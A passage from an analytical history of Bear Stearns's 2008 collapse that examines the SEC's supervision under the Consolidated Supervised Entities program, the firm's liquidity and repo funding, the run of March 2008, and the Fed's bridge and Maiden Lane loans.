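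The breach casts doubt on the quality of the numbers, since Bear Stearns watched its cash daily and still sent $3 billion in the wrong direction. The SEC's staff described the management of the pool as manual and prone to error. The firm had no written supervisory procedures for its treasury, and when it compared the pool with its general ledger each day, it checked only for major discrepancies. But the breach was small and brief, and it does not show that the firm was short of cash in January.

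The table also shows that the pool did not grow steadily. Undoing the mistaken payment would have brought it to only $7.8 billion, less than half the November figure, and it then doubled in about a week. A pool that can change this much in normal business is a poor guide to how long a firm could survive. A supervisor who received only monthly figures could also easily have missed the low point.

### The move to secured funding

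The SEC Office of Inspector General thought Bear Stearns's move from short-term unsecured debt to secured loans was partly a sign of weakness. As the mortgage crisis deepened, unsecured lenders demanded more interest. By March 2008 a ten-year Bear Stearns bond yielded 4.6 percentage points more than US Treasury debt, up from 3.62 points when the firm had issued it shortly before.

Bear Stearns could reduce its borrowing costs by offering collateral or by raising more capital, which would give unsecured lenders more protection. It raised no new capital in 2007 or 2008. The auditors concluded that the firm met the capital requirement but did not have enough capital to attract the unsecured loans its business needed. If they were right, the SEC's capital test was also too weak, and a better liquidity test would have solved only part of the problem.

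The dates don't fully fit this argument. Bear Stearns began the move in late 2006, after a very profitable period, so the high interest rates of 2008 cannot explain why it started, though they may explain why it continued.

The one-year test made the move from unsecured debt to repo look better than it was. Suppose the invented firm replaces 6 of its 12 in unsecured debt with overnight repo. It now has 6 in unsecured debt and 66 in repo, so its surplus on the test rises from 6 to 12. But if a quarter of the repo lenders leave and customers withdraw 5, the firm needs 21.5 within days, and its shortage is 3.5 instead of the 2 it would have been before the change. Bear Stearns did not cite the test as a motive in its documents, but a supervisor relying on the test would have seen an improvement.

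The firm's reasoning is clearest in a memorandum of 14 June 2007 to its chief financial officer. *Liquidity Pool* (Upton and Stacconi, 2007) sets out how large the parent's pool should be. Until then, the treasury had used much of this cash to finance the firm's securities. Once repo financed them instead, the firm could set the cash aside. That explains why the memorandum gives a pool of $17.6 billion using end-of-April figures, while the SEC's data put the actual pool at $7.6 billion in May.

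| Possible need for cash | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Larger haircuts on repo | 5.7 |
| Companies drawing on loans promised to them | 5.4 |
| Derivatives collateral, including after a rating cut | 2.1 |
| Planned surplus | 2.0 |
| Replacing letters of credit at clearing houses and exchanges | 1.2 |
| Securities financed through customers' short sales | 0.9 |
| Support for a subsidiary, BSFP | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **17.6** |

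The largest item on the list covered lenders who asked for more collateral, but no item covered lenders who stopped lending. Upton and Stacconi expected the change to bring the firm closer to the industry's best practice. In their comparison, the proposed pool equaled 24.5 percent of equity and long-term debt, against 29.3 percent at Goldman Sachs and 23.5 percent at Lehman Brothers.

The SEC's staff also believed the plan had helped Bear Stearns through the summer of 2007, when the hedge funds failed. This may be true, since committed secured loans help when unsecured lenders are leaving. But that experience may also have made the firm and its supervisor too confident about the next crisis.

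### Whether anyone could have foreseen the loss of repo

Sirri defended the SEC by arguing that almost every supervisor had made the same assumption. In May 2008 he told a Senate subcommittee that no well-capitalized and liquid major investment bank had previously lost its short-term secured funding in a crisis of confidence. In March 2009 he said that the CSE program, like "most existing regulatory models," had not accounted for the possibility that secured funding could disappear even against Treasury securities. Supervisors using those models, for commercial banks as well as investment banks, expected at most that secured funding would come on worse terms. The SEC Office of Inspector General reported a stronger version of the claim, that no regulatory model had accounted for the possibility.

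The milder version is well supported. Bernanke said much the same about firms and regulators in July 2008, and the Bear Stearns memorandum made the same assumption a year earlier. Looking back, Sirri thought the SEC's commissioners would have found a warning about the firm's funding absurd eighteen months before the collapse. The firm was very profitable and financed itself as its competitors did.

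The mistake was widely shared, but the SEC Office of Inspector General found evidence that Bear Stearns had partly recognized it. By late 2006 the firm had developed a 60-day analysis of its cash inflows and outflows, which it could update daily. The auditors said this analysis did not assume that secured funding would always be available. Bear Stearns was also arranging committed secured loans, which suggests it did not expect repo lenders to stay in every crisis. The auditors concluded that the firm's planning was more realistic than the SEC's test and that the events of March 2008 had not wholly surprised it.

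They criticized the SEC's test for its one-year period and its assumption about secured funding. The criticism of the period is weaker than it looks, because more unsecured debt falls due in a year than in 60 days, which made the SEC's test stricter than a 60-day test in that respect. Sixty days was closer to the length of a real crisis, and the auditors noted that a firm could raise new capital in an orderly way in about that time. But a 60-day test that assumed lenders would renew every repo would also have missed the run.

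The 60-day analysis is good evidence against the SEC, but it assumed that Bear Stearns could draw on its existing credit lines. The firm planned to count unused lines only if the banks had committed to them, and to extend the analysis to a full year. Bear Stearns told the SEC that it had $6 billion to $8 billion in committed unsecured lines from 15 to 20 banks, but that it probably could not draw even these in full in a falling market.

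The June 2007 memorandum also weakens the auditors' case. If the treasurers had expected repo lenders to leave, they would presumably have kept some cash for that event. The evidence fits the more limited conclusion that Bear Stearns knew some secured loans were unreliable and tried to replace them with firmer ones, but did not prepare for many lenders to leave at once. The SEC could examine the parent's books, so its staff could have found reasons there to doubt their own test, but not a forecast of what happened in March 2008.

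Sirri also argued that no parent company's pool can withstand a run. The numbers support him, since Bear Stearns had more than $130 billion in secured borrowing in November 2007 and its pool never exceeded $21 billion. But a supervisor can still run a useful test by assuming that only some lenders leave, for example a quarter of them, and can respond to the results by requiring longer loans as well as a larger pool.

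After the rescue, the SEC's staff and the Fed wrote scenarios for shorter and more extreme events with a substantial loss of secured funding. These were in place by June 2008, according to Sirri's *Testimony Concerning Oversight of Risk Management at Investment Banks* (2008), and the firms had to meet them in addition to the one-year test. The SEC collected funding figures from all four remaining firms every day and pressed them to rely less on repo that lenders could end overnight. It also looked for mismatches in their "matched books", where a firm borrows in the repo market to finance its loans to customers. If the firm's lenders withdraw before its customers have to repay, the firm has to find the difference in cash.

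The SEC and the Fed made these changes in about three months, so the new test was not technically difficult. Before March 2008, the SEC would have had a harder time persuading profitable firms to pay for it.

### Why the right test depended on the Fed

Albert Kyle, a University of Maryland finance professor who advised the auditors, pointed out that the right assumption about repo depends on what the central bank will do. If a firm can always borrow from the central bank against good collateral, it does not matter much whether private lenders renew, because the firm can take the returned securities to the central bank. In that case, a test that assumes continued secured funding is appropriate. If the central bank might refuse, the firm has to arrange committed loans elsewhere before the crisis.

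In the invented example, the firm was 2 short after its lenders returned the collateral for 15 of repo. If the Fed lends 15 against those securities on the same day, the firm has 13 left, but if the Fed refuses, the firm defaults, even though its balance sheet and the lenders' withdrawals are the same in both cases.

The SEC's position was inconsistent. Sirri told the Senate that the program heavily emphasized liquidity because investment banks had no lender of last resort. Yet the test was based on the assumption that someone would always lend against good collateral. This assumption was understandable because private lenders had done so in earlier crises, but they had no obligation to continue.

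The Fed could not easily have said in advance whether it would lend. A promise to lend would have added to moral hazard, and a firm refusal might not have been believed. But this uncertainty gave the SEC a reason to use the more cautious assumption, especially because the Fed had not used its power to lend to non-banks since the Great Depression.

The SEC's Office of Inspector General recommended that the SEC consult the Fed and state what firms should assume about secured lending in a crisis, including lending by the Fed. Sirri's division agreed, but the SEC ended the program the day after the audit's date.

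By then the Fed had changed its policy and, from 17 March 2008, let the remaining investment banks borrow from it against collateral. This made the SEC's old assumption more realistic, but the change came just after Bear Stearns had needed such loans. Sirri said the SEC still told the firms to assume only limited access to the Fed in the new scenarios. This was sensible because the Fed had described its lending as temporary.

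## The view that the SEC lacked the power or the will to act

The SEC would have learned from a better stress test that Bear Stearns relied too heavily on repo, but it would still have had to get the firm to change. Christopher Cox blamed the program's voluntary basis, which let the firms leave whenever they liked. H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, concluded that the staff had seen many of Bear Stearns's weaknesses but had not used their influence over the firm.

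### The argument that the firms could leave

On 23 September 2008 Cox told the Senate Banking Committee that the past six months had shown that voluntary regulation does not work, according to InvestmentNews' *Cox* (2008). He blamed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for the gap in regulatory authority. Kotz's office published its audit three days later. In an SEC statement that day, Cox said that the firms' freedom to withdraw had "diminished the perceived mandate" of the CSE program, and that the main findings ultimately came from the lack of specific legal authority over the parent companies.

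The SEC ended the program that day, Friday 26 September, when there was little left to supervise. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* noted that Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies supervised by the Fed.

Cox had made this argument before the audit report came out. In July he asked Congress for a mandatory system in which the SEC could set capital and liquidity standards for the parent companies, restrict a weakening firm's operations and make it sell businesses. Sirri's Division of Trading and Markets also told the auditors that the firms' right to leave created tension whenever the SEC wanted stricter requirements.

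This is plausible, but a firm that left would have lost the advantages it had joined for, unless it accepted the Fed as its supervisor. A firm might have threatened to leave over a demand for billions of dollars in new capital, but it would have been unlikely to do so over a request to finish checking its mortgage models. In his statement, Cox gave no example of a firm that had refused a request or threatened to leave.

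### What the staff knew about the firm's mortgages

The SEC Office of Inspector General found that before Bear Stearns joined the program in November 2005, the SEC's staff knew that the firm's holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for several years. The holdings at times exceeded the firm's internal limits. Under the Basel standards, supervisors were supposed to act if a bank did not deal adequately with such a concentration. The office found that the SEC made no effort to limit Bear Stearns's concentration.

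A firm with so many mortgages needs models to estimate their value when there is too little trading to provide reliable market prices. It also needs people independent of the traders to check those models. In 2006 Bear Stearns's risk managers specialized in exotic derivatives, although the firm was concentrating more and more on mortgages. They were short of staff, and key people left at critical times. The people who checked the models sat at the same desk as the traders, which helped them communicate but made it harder for the checkers to remain independent.

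Albert Kyle, the auditors' expert, thought the traders might be using their own models for hedging. If so, the value-at-risk figures sent to the SEC reflected a different risk from the one the traders thought they were taking. He concluded that Bear Stearns should have reviewed its mortgage models before the subprime crisis began in February 2007. The firm was still working on the review when it collapsed.

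Bear Stearns was also slow to test how a fall in the mortgage market would affect it. In 2005 it showed the SEC a list of proposed stress scenarios, most of them about residential mortgages, but Kyle found no document showing that it had run them before 2007. In the spring of 2006, problems at a subsidiary led the SEC's staff to identify the types of risk that became the US subprime crisis less than a year later, but they did not press the firm to add a collapse of the subprime market to its scenarios or to reduce its exposure.

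In February 2007 the firm told the SEC that it had written down its "residuals", the parts of a mortgage securitization that take losses first. The staff described a meltdown worse than anything the firm could have predicted. In July the firm reported losses of $570 million for the month. It did not develop a scenario for a housing-led recession until late 2007, when much of its mortgage inventory was already hard to sell.

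Sirri's division replied that Bear Stearns's scenarios were in line with industry practice and that the whole banking sector had failed to foresee the scale of the housing decline. That is a fair defense against the charge that the SEC should have predicted the mortgage crisis, but it does not explain why the staff let the firm go more than two years without a finished review of its mortgage models.

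### Leverage and the pressure to raise capital

The simplest measure of leverage is a firm's total assets divided by its capital. Bear Stearns's ratio was about 33 to 1, so its equity was about 3 percent of its assets. The CSE program set no limit on this ratio, although banking regulators set one for banks. The firm could therefore have very high leverage and still exceed the 10 percent Basel requirement.

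Sirri's division maintained that leverage had no direct connection with liquidity. The auditors answered that high leverage can weaken lenders' confidence. They noted that in early 2006 the SEC's staff believed Bear Stearns was still managing its balance sheet at the end of each quarter. To the auditors, this suggested the firm knew the market was watching its leverage. The link between leverage and lenders' confidence is reasonable, but leverage alone can't explain why Bear Stearns was the first to fail, because other investment banks were also highly leveraged.

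Kyle looked for signs that the SEC had required Bear Stearns to raise new equity, or had informally pressed it to, and found none before March 2008, when the staff asked whether the firm was considering it. He thought the division had behaved as though it had no mandate to demand more capital while the Basel ratio stayed above 10 percent. But the Basel standards called for supervisors to keep banks above the minimum and to step in early.

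Cox and the auditors are closer than they seem. Staff who doubt their authority to demand more capital will probably not demand it, and their files will look the same as those of staff who want to avoid a confrontation. Kyle could also have missed pressure that nobody wrote down, because he relied largely on the supervisors' memoranda, while they worked mainly through meetings and informal conversations.

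Some evidence suggests that the SEC could make demands when it chose to. Sirri's division said it had sometimes required firms to deduct the full value of illiquid assets, such as mortgage residuals, from their capital. It also encouraged Bear Stearns to report its risks more clearly, which the firm was working on. After the rescue, the remaining firms accepted tougher liquidity scenarios while the program was still voluntary, though by then they had seen Bear Stearns fail and could borrow from the Fed.

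The SEC could have taken some steps without the firms' consent to stricter rules, such as talking to their directors or senior executives about how much risk they were willing to take. SEC staff did not do this at any firm in the program before the collapse. At Bear Stearns, such a conversation could have shown whether the board wanted the growing mortgage exposure or had just not stopped it.

### Whether the 2004 rule removed a leverage limit

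A more serious accusation is that the SEC itself caused the high leverage when it created the program. *2004 SEC Vote that Changed Net Capital Rule*, a law firm's blog post, summarized a New York Times article saying that the vote of 28 April 2004 gave the investment banks an exemption they had obtained from an old limit on their brokerage units' debt, which freed money for the parent companies to invest in mortgage securities and credit derivatives. Lee Pickard, a former director of Sirri's division, likewise blamed the losses of Bear Stearns and other large broker-dealers on too little net capital and the lack of constraints on debt.

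The tests in the SEC's old capital rule applied to broker-dealers, not to their parent companies. One test limited a broker-dealer's debt to 15 times its net capital. A broker-dealer could instead hold net capital of at least $250,000 or 2 percent of its "aggregate debit items" (mainly money customers owed it), whichever was greater. The popular account is that the SEC abolished a leverage cap of 15 to 1, or 12 to 1 in some versions, and that the firms then went to 33 to 1. But the figure of 33 to 1 compares the assets of the whole group with its equity, so the two ratios are not comparable.

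The net capital rule had never contained a 15-to-1 cap on investment banks as a whole, so the SEC did not remove one. Sirri told a Senate subcommittee in March 2009 that adopting the Basel standard had not reduced the broker-dealers' capital.

The SEC can still be criticized, more narrowly, for not setting a leverage limit for whole groups when it began to supervise them in 2004, although it could have. It required each broker-dealer to hold at least $500 million in net capital and at least $1 billion before deductions for market and credit risk. The broker-dealer also had to notify the SEC if its capital before those deductions fell below $5 billion. These fixed amounts applied to the broker-dealer and did not limit the group's total borrowing.

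### Few staff and unfinished inspections

About 13 people monitored the firms, in teams of three. They had backgrounds in economics, accounting and finance, met regularly with the firms' staff and reviewed the firms' filings. Another seven people, two in Washington and five in New York, were responsible for inspections, and their office had no head. After the rescue, Cox asked Congress for dedicated funding, and the SEC sought to increase the program's staff from about 25 to 40.

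The best time for the SEC to make demands of a firm was while its application was pending, because the firm could not use the new capital method without the SEC's approval. Yet the SEC approved four of the five investment banks before its examiners had finished their inspections. Two of the firms had not yet answered the examiners' letter listing their deficiencies, and the examiners had not yet sent Bear Stearns its letter.

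The examiners had found that Bear Stearns did not keep its internal auditors' working papers. They and Sirri's division had agreed that the SEC should resolve this with the firm before approving it. The division later said it believed the firm had corrected the problem, but it never checked. It defended the early approvals by saying it had discussed the open issues with the firms and was comfortable with their answers. Cox's argument about voluntary supervision is weakest here, since a firm still waiting for approval cannot threaten to withdraw from the program.

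In March 2007 Cox moved responsibility for inspecting the parent companies from the SEC's examination office to Sirri's division. He wanted the people who supervised the firms to work closely with those who tested their controls. The change took effect for Morgan Stanley in September, after the examiners finished an inspection already under way. By mid-September 2008, 18 months after Cox's decision, the division had completed no inspections, although three were in progress. The SEC never inspected Bear Stearns's group-wide risk management again after the inspection for the firm's application.

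The transfer also left no one following up on old findings. The division considered them immaterial and assumed that the examiners would follow up, while the examiners thought the job now belonged to the division. The division tracked problems through emails and monthly memoranda, and when the auditors asked what had happened to 20 sampled issues, its staff had to do detailed research to answer some of the questions.

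Sirri's division also let the firms' internal auditors report on risk controls, although the rule required external auditors to do this. Kotz's office found no sign that the SEC's commissioners had authorized the division to make this change.

### Data that stayed inside one division

The Fed complained that the SEC held figures the Fed needed. Staff elsewhere in the SEC had much the same problem. The Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews companies' public filings, had received a briefing on how the CSE program worked but did not get details of what the firms reported. Its staff could not tell the auditors whether the information would be useful, because they did not know what it was. The examiners, who still inspected the broker-dealers, had no access to the firms' CSE filings or to what the supervisors learned in meetings.

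The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 2007 that the examiners and the supervisors should communicate better. The two offices said they were working on an agreement, but they never finished it. The SEC did not need a new law or any investment bank's consent to do this.

The review of Bear Stearns's annual report for 2006 shows how slowly questions could move through the SEC.

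| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2007 | Bear Stearns files the report |
| 27 September 2007 | The SEC's filing reviewers ask for more information on subprime mortgages |
| 12 October 2007 | Original deadline for a reply |
| Early November 2007 | Extended deadline, which the firm misses |
| 31 January 2008 | Bear Stearns replies |
| 4 March 2008 | First reviewer finishes reading the reply |
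| 2 April 2008 | Second reviewer finishes, after the rescue |

Bear Stearns filed the report in the same month that it told Sirri's staff about the write-downs on its mortgage residuals. More than seven months later, another part of the SEC wrote to ask the firm about its subprime exposure. Sirri's staff might have been able to tell its reviewers much sooner what to ask.

The delay had other causes. The reviewers met their only internal deadline, which was to send questions before Bear Stearns's next financial year ended on 30 November. The firm then took about four months to answer, and the SEC kept granting extensions.

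Kotz's office thought the reply contained information investors could have used, including how much the firm had invested in securities backed by subprime mortgages. It added that publishing the reply might have helped dispel the rumors of March 2008. But precise figures on subprime holdings could also have frightened lenders. The SEC also did not publish such correspondence until it had resolved the issues, so even a much faster review might not have made the figures public in time.

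### A program in which filing was compulsory

If the SEC failed because it lacked legal authority, it should have supervised better where it had that authority. Kotz's office, the SEC Office of Inspector General, came close to testing this in a companion audit of the same date. It examined the Broker-Dealer Risk Assessment program, which collects information about the parents and other affiliates of broker-dealers with at least $20 million in capital.

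Congress authorized the program in 1990, after the collapse of the securities group Drexel Burnham Lambert. Drexel's parent had taken some $220 million out of its broker-dealer in short-term loans over about three weeks without the SEC's knowledge. The new law let the SEC require regular reports on the other companies in a broker-dealer's group.

Eighteen years later, the SEC was still running the program under temporary rules from 1992. A 2002 audit had recommended that it update the rules and make them final. Nearly a third of the firms had failed to file the required documents, and the SEC had not enforced the requirement. It tracked the filing status of 146 broker-dealers but reviewed only six in detail. The program had one full-time specialist and one part-time accountant.

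With so few people, it made sense for the SEC to concentrate on six firms, which held about 43 percent of customer accounts at US broker-dealers. But the SEC had the power to make the others file and did not use it. The comparison with the CSE program is imperfect, because the 1990 law let the SEC collect information about parent companies but not set their capital or liquidity. Still, a mandatory CSE program would probably have had many of the same problems if the SEC had run it with as few people and as little follow-up.

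### What the SEC disputed and what the auditors left open

The SEC's managers agreed with 21 of the 26 recommendations in the main audit. Sirri's division agreed to press firms more aggressively about concentrated holdings and to reconsider whether to limit leverage. It rejected three recommendations: to review firms' communication plans for a crisis, to follow up the examiners' old findings, and to finish all inspections before approving new firms. The Division of Corporation Finance rejected two, on deadlines for reviewing filings and for answering its questions.

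The SEC could have carried out all five rejected recommendations without new powers over the investment banks, which makes it hard to accept Cox's claim that the main findings resulted from a lack of legal authority. His argument is much stronger on capital and leverage, where the SEC would have had to ask profitable firms to give up some of their business.

Kotz's office called the program's failure to carry out its mission "undisputable", because the mission included protecting the wider financial system and the Fed had had to intervene. But the office did not try to determine why Bear Stearns collapsed, and said it had no specific evidence that any of the deficiencies had directly contributed. More capital, fewer mortgages or better models might have given lenders less reason to withdraw in March 2008, but the auditors did not establish that any of these would have stopped the run.

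## Whether earlier knowledge would have changed the rescue

In March 2008 the SEC received Bear Stearns's liquidity figures every day and the Fed did not, yet officials at both agencies realized at almost the same time that the firm was about to fail. According to the Senate Banking Committee, Geithner and Robert Steel of the Treasury told senators that they, like Bernanke, had known no more than about 24 hours ahead, and Cox replied that the firm's cash had dropped on 13 March.

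The SEC's figures therefore might not have given the Fed more time. That depends partly on what each agency could see during the week of the run.

### The run, 10 to 13 March

On Monday 10 March the New York Fed began passing market rumors about Bear Stearns to the SEC. Bond traders had heard that European institutions had stopped trading with the firm, according to *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (Geithner, 2008). Some hedge funds were withdrawing cash, some money market funds were cutting their holdings of the firm's short-term debt, and some large investment banks refused trades that would expose them to it.

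On Tuesday the Fed announced the Term Securities Lending Facility, which would let primary dealers borrow Treasury securities against mortgage securities that were harder to sell. The facility was not due to open until later in the month. On Wednesday Bear Stearns's lawyers asked the New York Fed whether it could start sooner, but it was not ready, according to Yale New Bagehot's *United States*, a case study of the Fed's emergency loan. The request gave the Fed a sign of trouble from the firm itself a day before it heard that the firm might go bankrupt, though a dealer might also have asked for early access as a precaution.

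The parent company's liquidity pool changed as follows.

| Date | Pool, $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 March | 21 | Cox |
| Start of the week of 10 March | about 18 | Calculated from the two sources below |
| Start of 13 March | 12.4 | Cox |
| End of 13 March | 2 | Cox |
| End of 14 March | "out of cash" | Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission |

Cox told the Senate Banking Committee that Bear Stearns's liquidity pool fell by more than $10 billion on Thursday alone. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put the fall over the week at $16 billion. The figures are consistent if the pool fell to the $2 billion Cox reported. It would then have started the week at about $18 billion and lost about $6 billion before Thursday.

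On Wednesday night, Bear Stearns's liquidity pool was about 40 percent below its peak of the previous week but still more than twice the $5 billion minimum the SEC had set for the firm. The SEC could see that Bear Stearns was losing cash quickly, but it could not tell that the firm had only one day left.

Alan Schwartz, Bear Stearns's chief executive, told the board on Thursday night that the firm would have $5 billion in the morning but would be overdrawn by $3 billion at Citibank, which leaves the same $2 billion, according to the meeting's minutes. Bear Stearns faced outflows of $12 billion to $15 billion over two days, according to Yale New Bagehot.

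The firm had few ways to raise the difference overnight. Selling securities would bring in cash only after three business days. When a customer withdrew money, the firm could need two days to release it from a protected account, and had to pay out its own cash in the meantime. It also had only $2.8 billion in unsecured credit lines, although it had told the SEC's inspectors that it had $6 billion to $8 billion in committed ones. Some banks may have withdrawn, or the firm may have counted the lines differently. Either way, the Fed would have overestimated how much the firm could borrow if it had relied on the SEC's figure.

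### The night of 13 March

On Thursday evening, SEC staff told the Fed and the Treasury on a conference call that Bear Stearns could not meet its obligations and planned to file for bankruptcy in the morning. According to Geithner, the SEC agreed and intended to spend the evening discussing with the firm what kind of filing to make.

The Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* gives a slightly different account, in which the firm's senior management notified the Fed. Both accounts can be true, since Schwartz testified that the firm had informed both agencies. A firm that needs a loan has its own reason to call the central bank, so the Fed would probably have received this last warning even if the SEC had told it nothing.

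The New York Fed then had to examine a firm it hardly knew. When one of its supervisors wanted to send a team and asked where Bear Stearns was, Michael Silva, Geithner's chief of staff, answered, "I don't know. Google it." Patricia Mosser, a senior official in the New York Fed's markets group, later said of the firm, "We'd never seen their collateral."

Officials disagreed about whether to lend. William Dudley, who headed the markets group, and Meg McConnell, a close adviser to Geithner, opposed the loan, according to Yale New Bagehot. Bernanke told Paulson that he would go ahead only if the Treasury protected the Fed from losses. Paulson said he was "prepared to do anything", but the Treasury never gave a guarantee.

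### The bridge loan

On Friday 14 March the New York Fed lent $12.9 billion to JPMorgan Chase, which lent it on to Bear Stearns. The Fed took $13.8 billion of Bear Stearns's assets as collateral. The loan was non-recourse to JPMorgan, so the Fed could not make JPMorgan pay if Bear Stearns defaulted, but it could still claim against Bear Stearns beyond the collateral.

The Fed could have lent to Bear Stearns directly under Section 13(3). It lent through JPMorgan instead because its lawyers had spent the night preparing a discount window loan, which only a bank could receive. JPMorgan was also Bear Stearns's clearing bank and already held much of the collateral.

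The Federal Reserve's report to Congress gives the loan's interest rate as 2.25 percent, but Yale New Bagehot gives 3.5 percent and cites three other Fed sources. The 3.5 percent figure is correct, because Bear Stearns paid nearly $4 million in interest when it repaid the loan on Monday. Three days' interest on $12.9 billion is about $3.8 million at 3.5 percent, but only $2.4 million at 2.25 percent.

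The loan kept the firm going until the weekend but did not stop the run. JPMorgan announced the loan shortly before 9 a.m. without giving its size. Bear Stearns's shares rose about 10 percent when trading opened, then fell nearly 40 percent within half an hour. In the afternoon the three main rating agencies cut the firm's credit ratings. State Street, a large bank, refused to lend to it overnight even after Geithner called to say the Fed was backing the firm.

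The Fed's board had authorized credit for up to 28 days, and Bear Stearns's executives thought they had four weeks to find a buyer or raise money. At 6:30 p.m. on Friday, Paulson and Geithner told Schwartz that he had until Sunday night. The New York Fed's general counsel later said the loan documents had always provided for an overnight loan. But policymakers had expected the announcement to calm the markets, and they changed their minds after one day of withdrawals. This suggests that on Friday morning they had no good estimate of how fast the firm was losing cash.

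### The sale and the Maiden Lane loan

Several institutions looked at Bear Stearns over the weekend, but only JPMorgan was willing to make a binding offer. On Sunday 16 March it agreed to pay $2 a share, or $236 million, and to immediately guarantee the firm's trading obligations. The New York Fed agreed in principle to lend $30 billion against assets valued at about the same amount.

This first agreement left the Fed with no cushion against a fall in the assets' value. The parties revised it on 24 March, when JPMorgan raised its price to $10 a share, strengthened its guarantee and agreed to bear the first $1 billion of losses on the assets. The Fed created a company, Maiden Lane LLC, to buy the assets. Yale New Bagehot gives the company's final funding as a $28.8 billion loan from the New York Fed and $1.2 billion from JPMorgan, but officials described the amounts in April as $29 billion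 and $1 billion.

| | Bridge loan | Maiden Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Fed loan | $12.9 billion | $28.8 billion |
| Value of the assets | $13.8 billion | about $30 billion |
| Cushion before the Fed lost money | 6.5 percent | 4 percent |
| Longest term | Overnight, with authority for 28 days | 10 years |
| Who bore the first loss | Bear Stearns | JPMorgan |

The Fed would receive all of its principal and interest before JPMorgan received anything, and would keep any profit left at the end. In return for taking the first loss, JPMorgan earned interest 4.5 percentage points above the Fed's rate. If losses exceeded JPMorgan's share, the Fed could not ask JPMorgan for more.

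Officials expected to recover the money by holding the assets until markets improved. Even full repayment would not show that Bear Stearns was solvent in March 2008, when the firm would have had to sell the same assets within days.

On 16 March, the Fed's board approved the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, a lending program for investment banks that opened the next day. Bernanke said the board approved it before knowing whether the sale of Bear Stearns would go through, because it expected pressure on the other dealers if the sale failed. By early April, dealers had borrowed $35 billion to $40 billion. James Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that Bear Stearns had borrowed $25 billion from the facility, with a JPMorgan guarantee.

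### What the Fed decided without data

| Judgment | What the Fed lacked | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| It could lend to Bear Stearns safely | A supervisor's knowledge of the firm's assets and losses | One night with the books, and the amount of collateral |
| The collateral was worth enough | Its own earlier valuation | JPMorgan's haircuts for the bridge loan; Bear Stearns's prices and BlackRock's advice for Maiden Lane |
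| The failure would spread | Detailed figures on other firms' funding and their exposure to Bear Stearns | An estimate of the gap in the payments system, credit derivatives data, and the similarity of other firms |

Under the law, the borrower's solvency mattered less than whether the loan would be repaid. Section 13(3) required the loan to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Fed, and the Fed's lawyers took this to mean that the Fed had to be reasonably confident of full repayment. Good collateral could provide that confidence even if the borrower was insolvent. Silva said the New York Fed did assess whether Bear Stearns was viable and concluded that it could lend safely. But Geithner later wrote that "in reality, we'd be taking some risk".

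The Fed depended on companies with a stake in the outcome to value the collateral. JPMorgan set the haircuts on the bridge loan, and the New York Fed's supervisors reviewed them. JPMorgan would not lose money if the haircuts were too small, because the loan was non-recourse. It also had a reason to want Bear Stearns to survive, because it was the firm's clearing bank and lent to it during the day. Dimon testified that JPMorgan's direct exposure was about zero and that any loans were fully collateralized, but a default during the day could still have left JPMorgan selling that collateral at very low prices.

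The judgment that other firms would fail had the least data behind it. Geithner thought Lehman Brothers would be next and Merrill Lynch after it, according to Yale New Bagehot. He testified that a default would have cast doubt on firms with a "superficial similarity" to Bear Stearns, whether or not they were sound. If lenders run from firms that merely look alike, resemblance is useful evidence of which firms are at risk. But to tell how long each firm would last, the Fed needed figures on the firm's cash and lenders, which its examiners began to collect only after the Fed had decided to lend.

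### What a few weeks might have changed

Earlier knowledge could have led to a capital increase, an earlier lending facility or a prepared sale. Bernanke told the Senate Banking Committee that banks in trouble usually have considerable time to raise capital or find a partner, and that Bear Stearns had very little. If the Fed had known earlier, it might have been able to give the firm more time.

New capital would have had to come well before March. On the night of 13 March Schwartz told his board that $1 billion to $2 billion in new capital would not be enough to stop the run. He thought a package from the private equity investor Chris Flowers might work, because it combined capital with a source of cash. Raising a larger amount in January might have reassured lenders, but the Fed had no power to order the firm to do so, and the SEC's staff had not pressed it to, even though they had the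 firm's figures. Schwartz, who had an obvious interest in the conclusion, testified that even with hindsight he could not think of anything the firm could have done to avoid the collapse.

Schwartz believed that an earlier lending facility would have saved the firm. He distinguished between a loan to one bank, which signals to the market that the bank is in trouble, and a precautionary facility open to all investment banks. He said that if the Fed had opened the discount window to all these banks in time, the collapse would have been "highly, highly unlikely". He was less sure that opening it on Thursday night, after the run had begun, would have been enough.

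Geithner doubted that access to Fed loans would have been enough, noting that the run sped up on Friday even though Bear Stearns had the bridge loan. Schwartz's distinction is a fair answer, but events in the following week support Geithner. From 17 March Bear Stearns had JPMorgan's guarantee and could borrow from a facility open to all primary dealers. Dimon testified that customers and trading partners kept leaving until JPMorgan widened the guarantee and raised its offer for the firm. The comparison is inexact because by then Bear Stearns had nearly gone bankrupt and its lenders doubted that shareholders would approve the sale.

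Better data also might not have led the Fed to open such a facility sooner. About two weeks before the rescue, Senator Christopher Dodd, the committee's chairman, had asked a panel of regulators about lending to broker-dealers through the discount window. All of them rejected the idea, including the Fed's vice chairman, Donald Kohn. Fed officials worried about moral hazard, and Geithner said he would not have supported the step on Sunday without the threat of a Bear Stearns default. They might have changed their minds if the data had shown that the firm was fragile, but probably not if it had shown a pool of $21 billion.

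The Fed could more easily have brought forward the Term Securities Lending Facility, which it had already decided to create. If it had known in February how heavily Bear Stearns relied on overnight repo, it would have had a good reason to open the facility at once instead of announcing it weeks ahead. This might have helped with mortgage securities, but it would have done less for a firm whose lenders were refusing even Treasury securities as collateral, as Cox said Bear's were by 13 March.

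There is a stronger argument that earlier knowledge would have helped the Fed prepare a sale. With several weeks, more buyers could have examined Bear Stearns, and the Fed could have valued the assets before agreeing to finance them. Geithner said that competing buyers would have been in the Fed's interest. The revision of 24 March also suggests that more time would have helped, since the Fed gained protection against the first $1 billion of losses only one week after the original deal. But JPMorgan also wanted changes to the merger agreement, so the Fed may have gotten better terms because of its bargaining position rather than new information.

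More time might not have removed the need for public money. Bernanke said JPMorgan needed help partly because time was short and partly because it could take on only so much risk. Dimon emphasized the second reason, saying JPMorgan already had plenty of mortgage exposure. Geithner told the senators that with more time he would have checked the assets more closely but used the same basic protections.

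### Why an earlier warning might have failed

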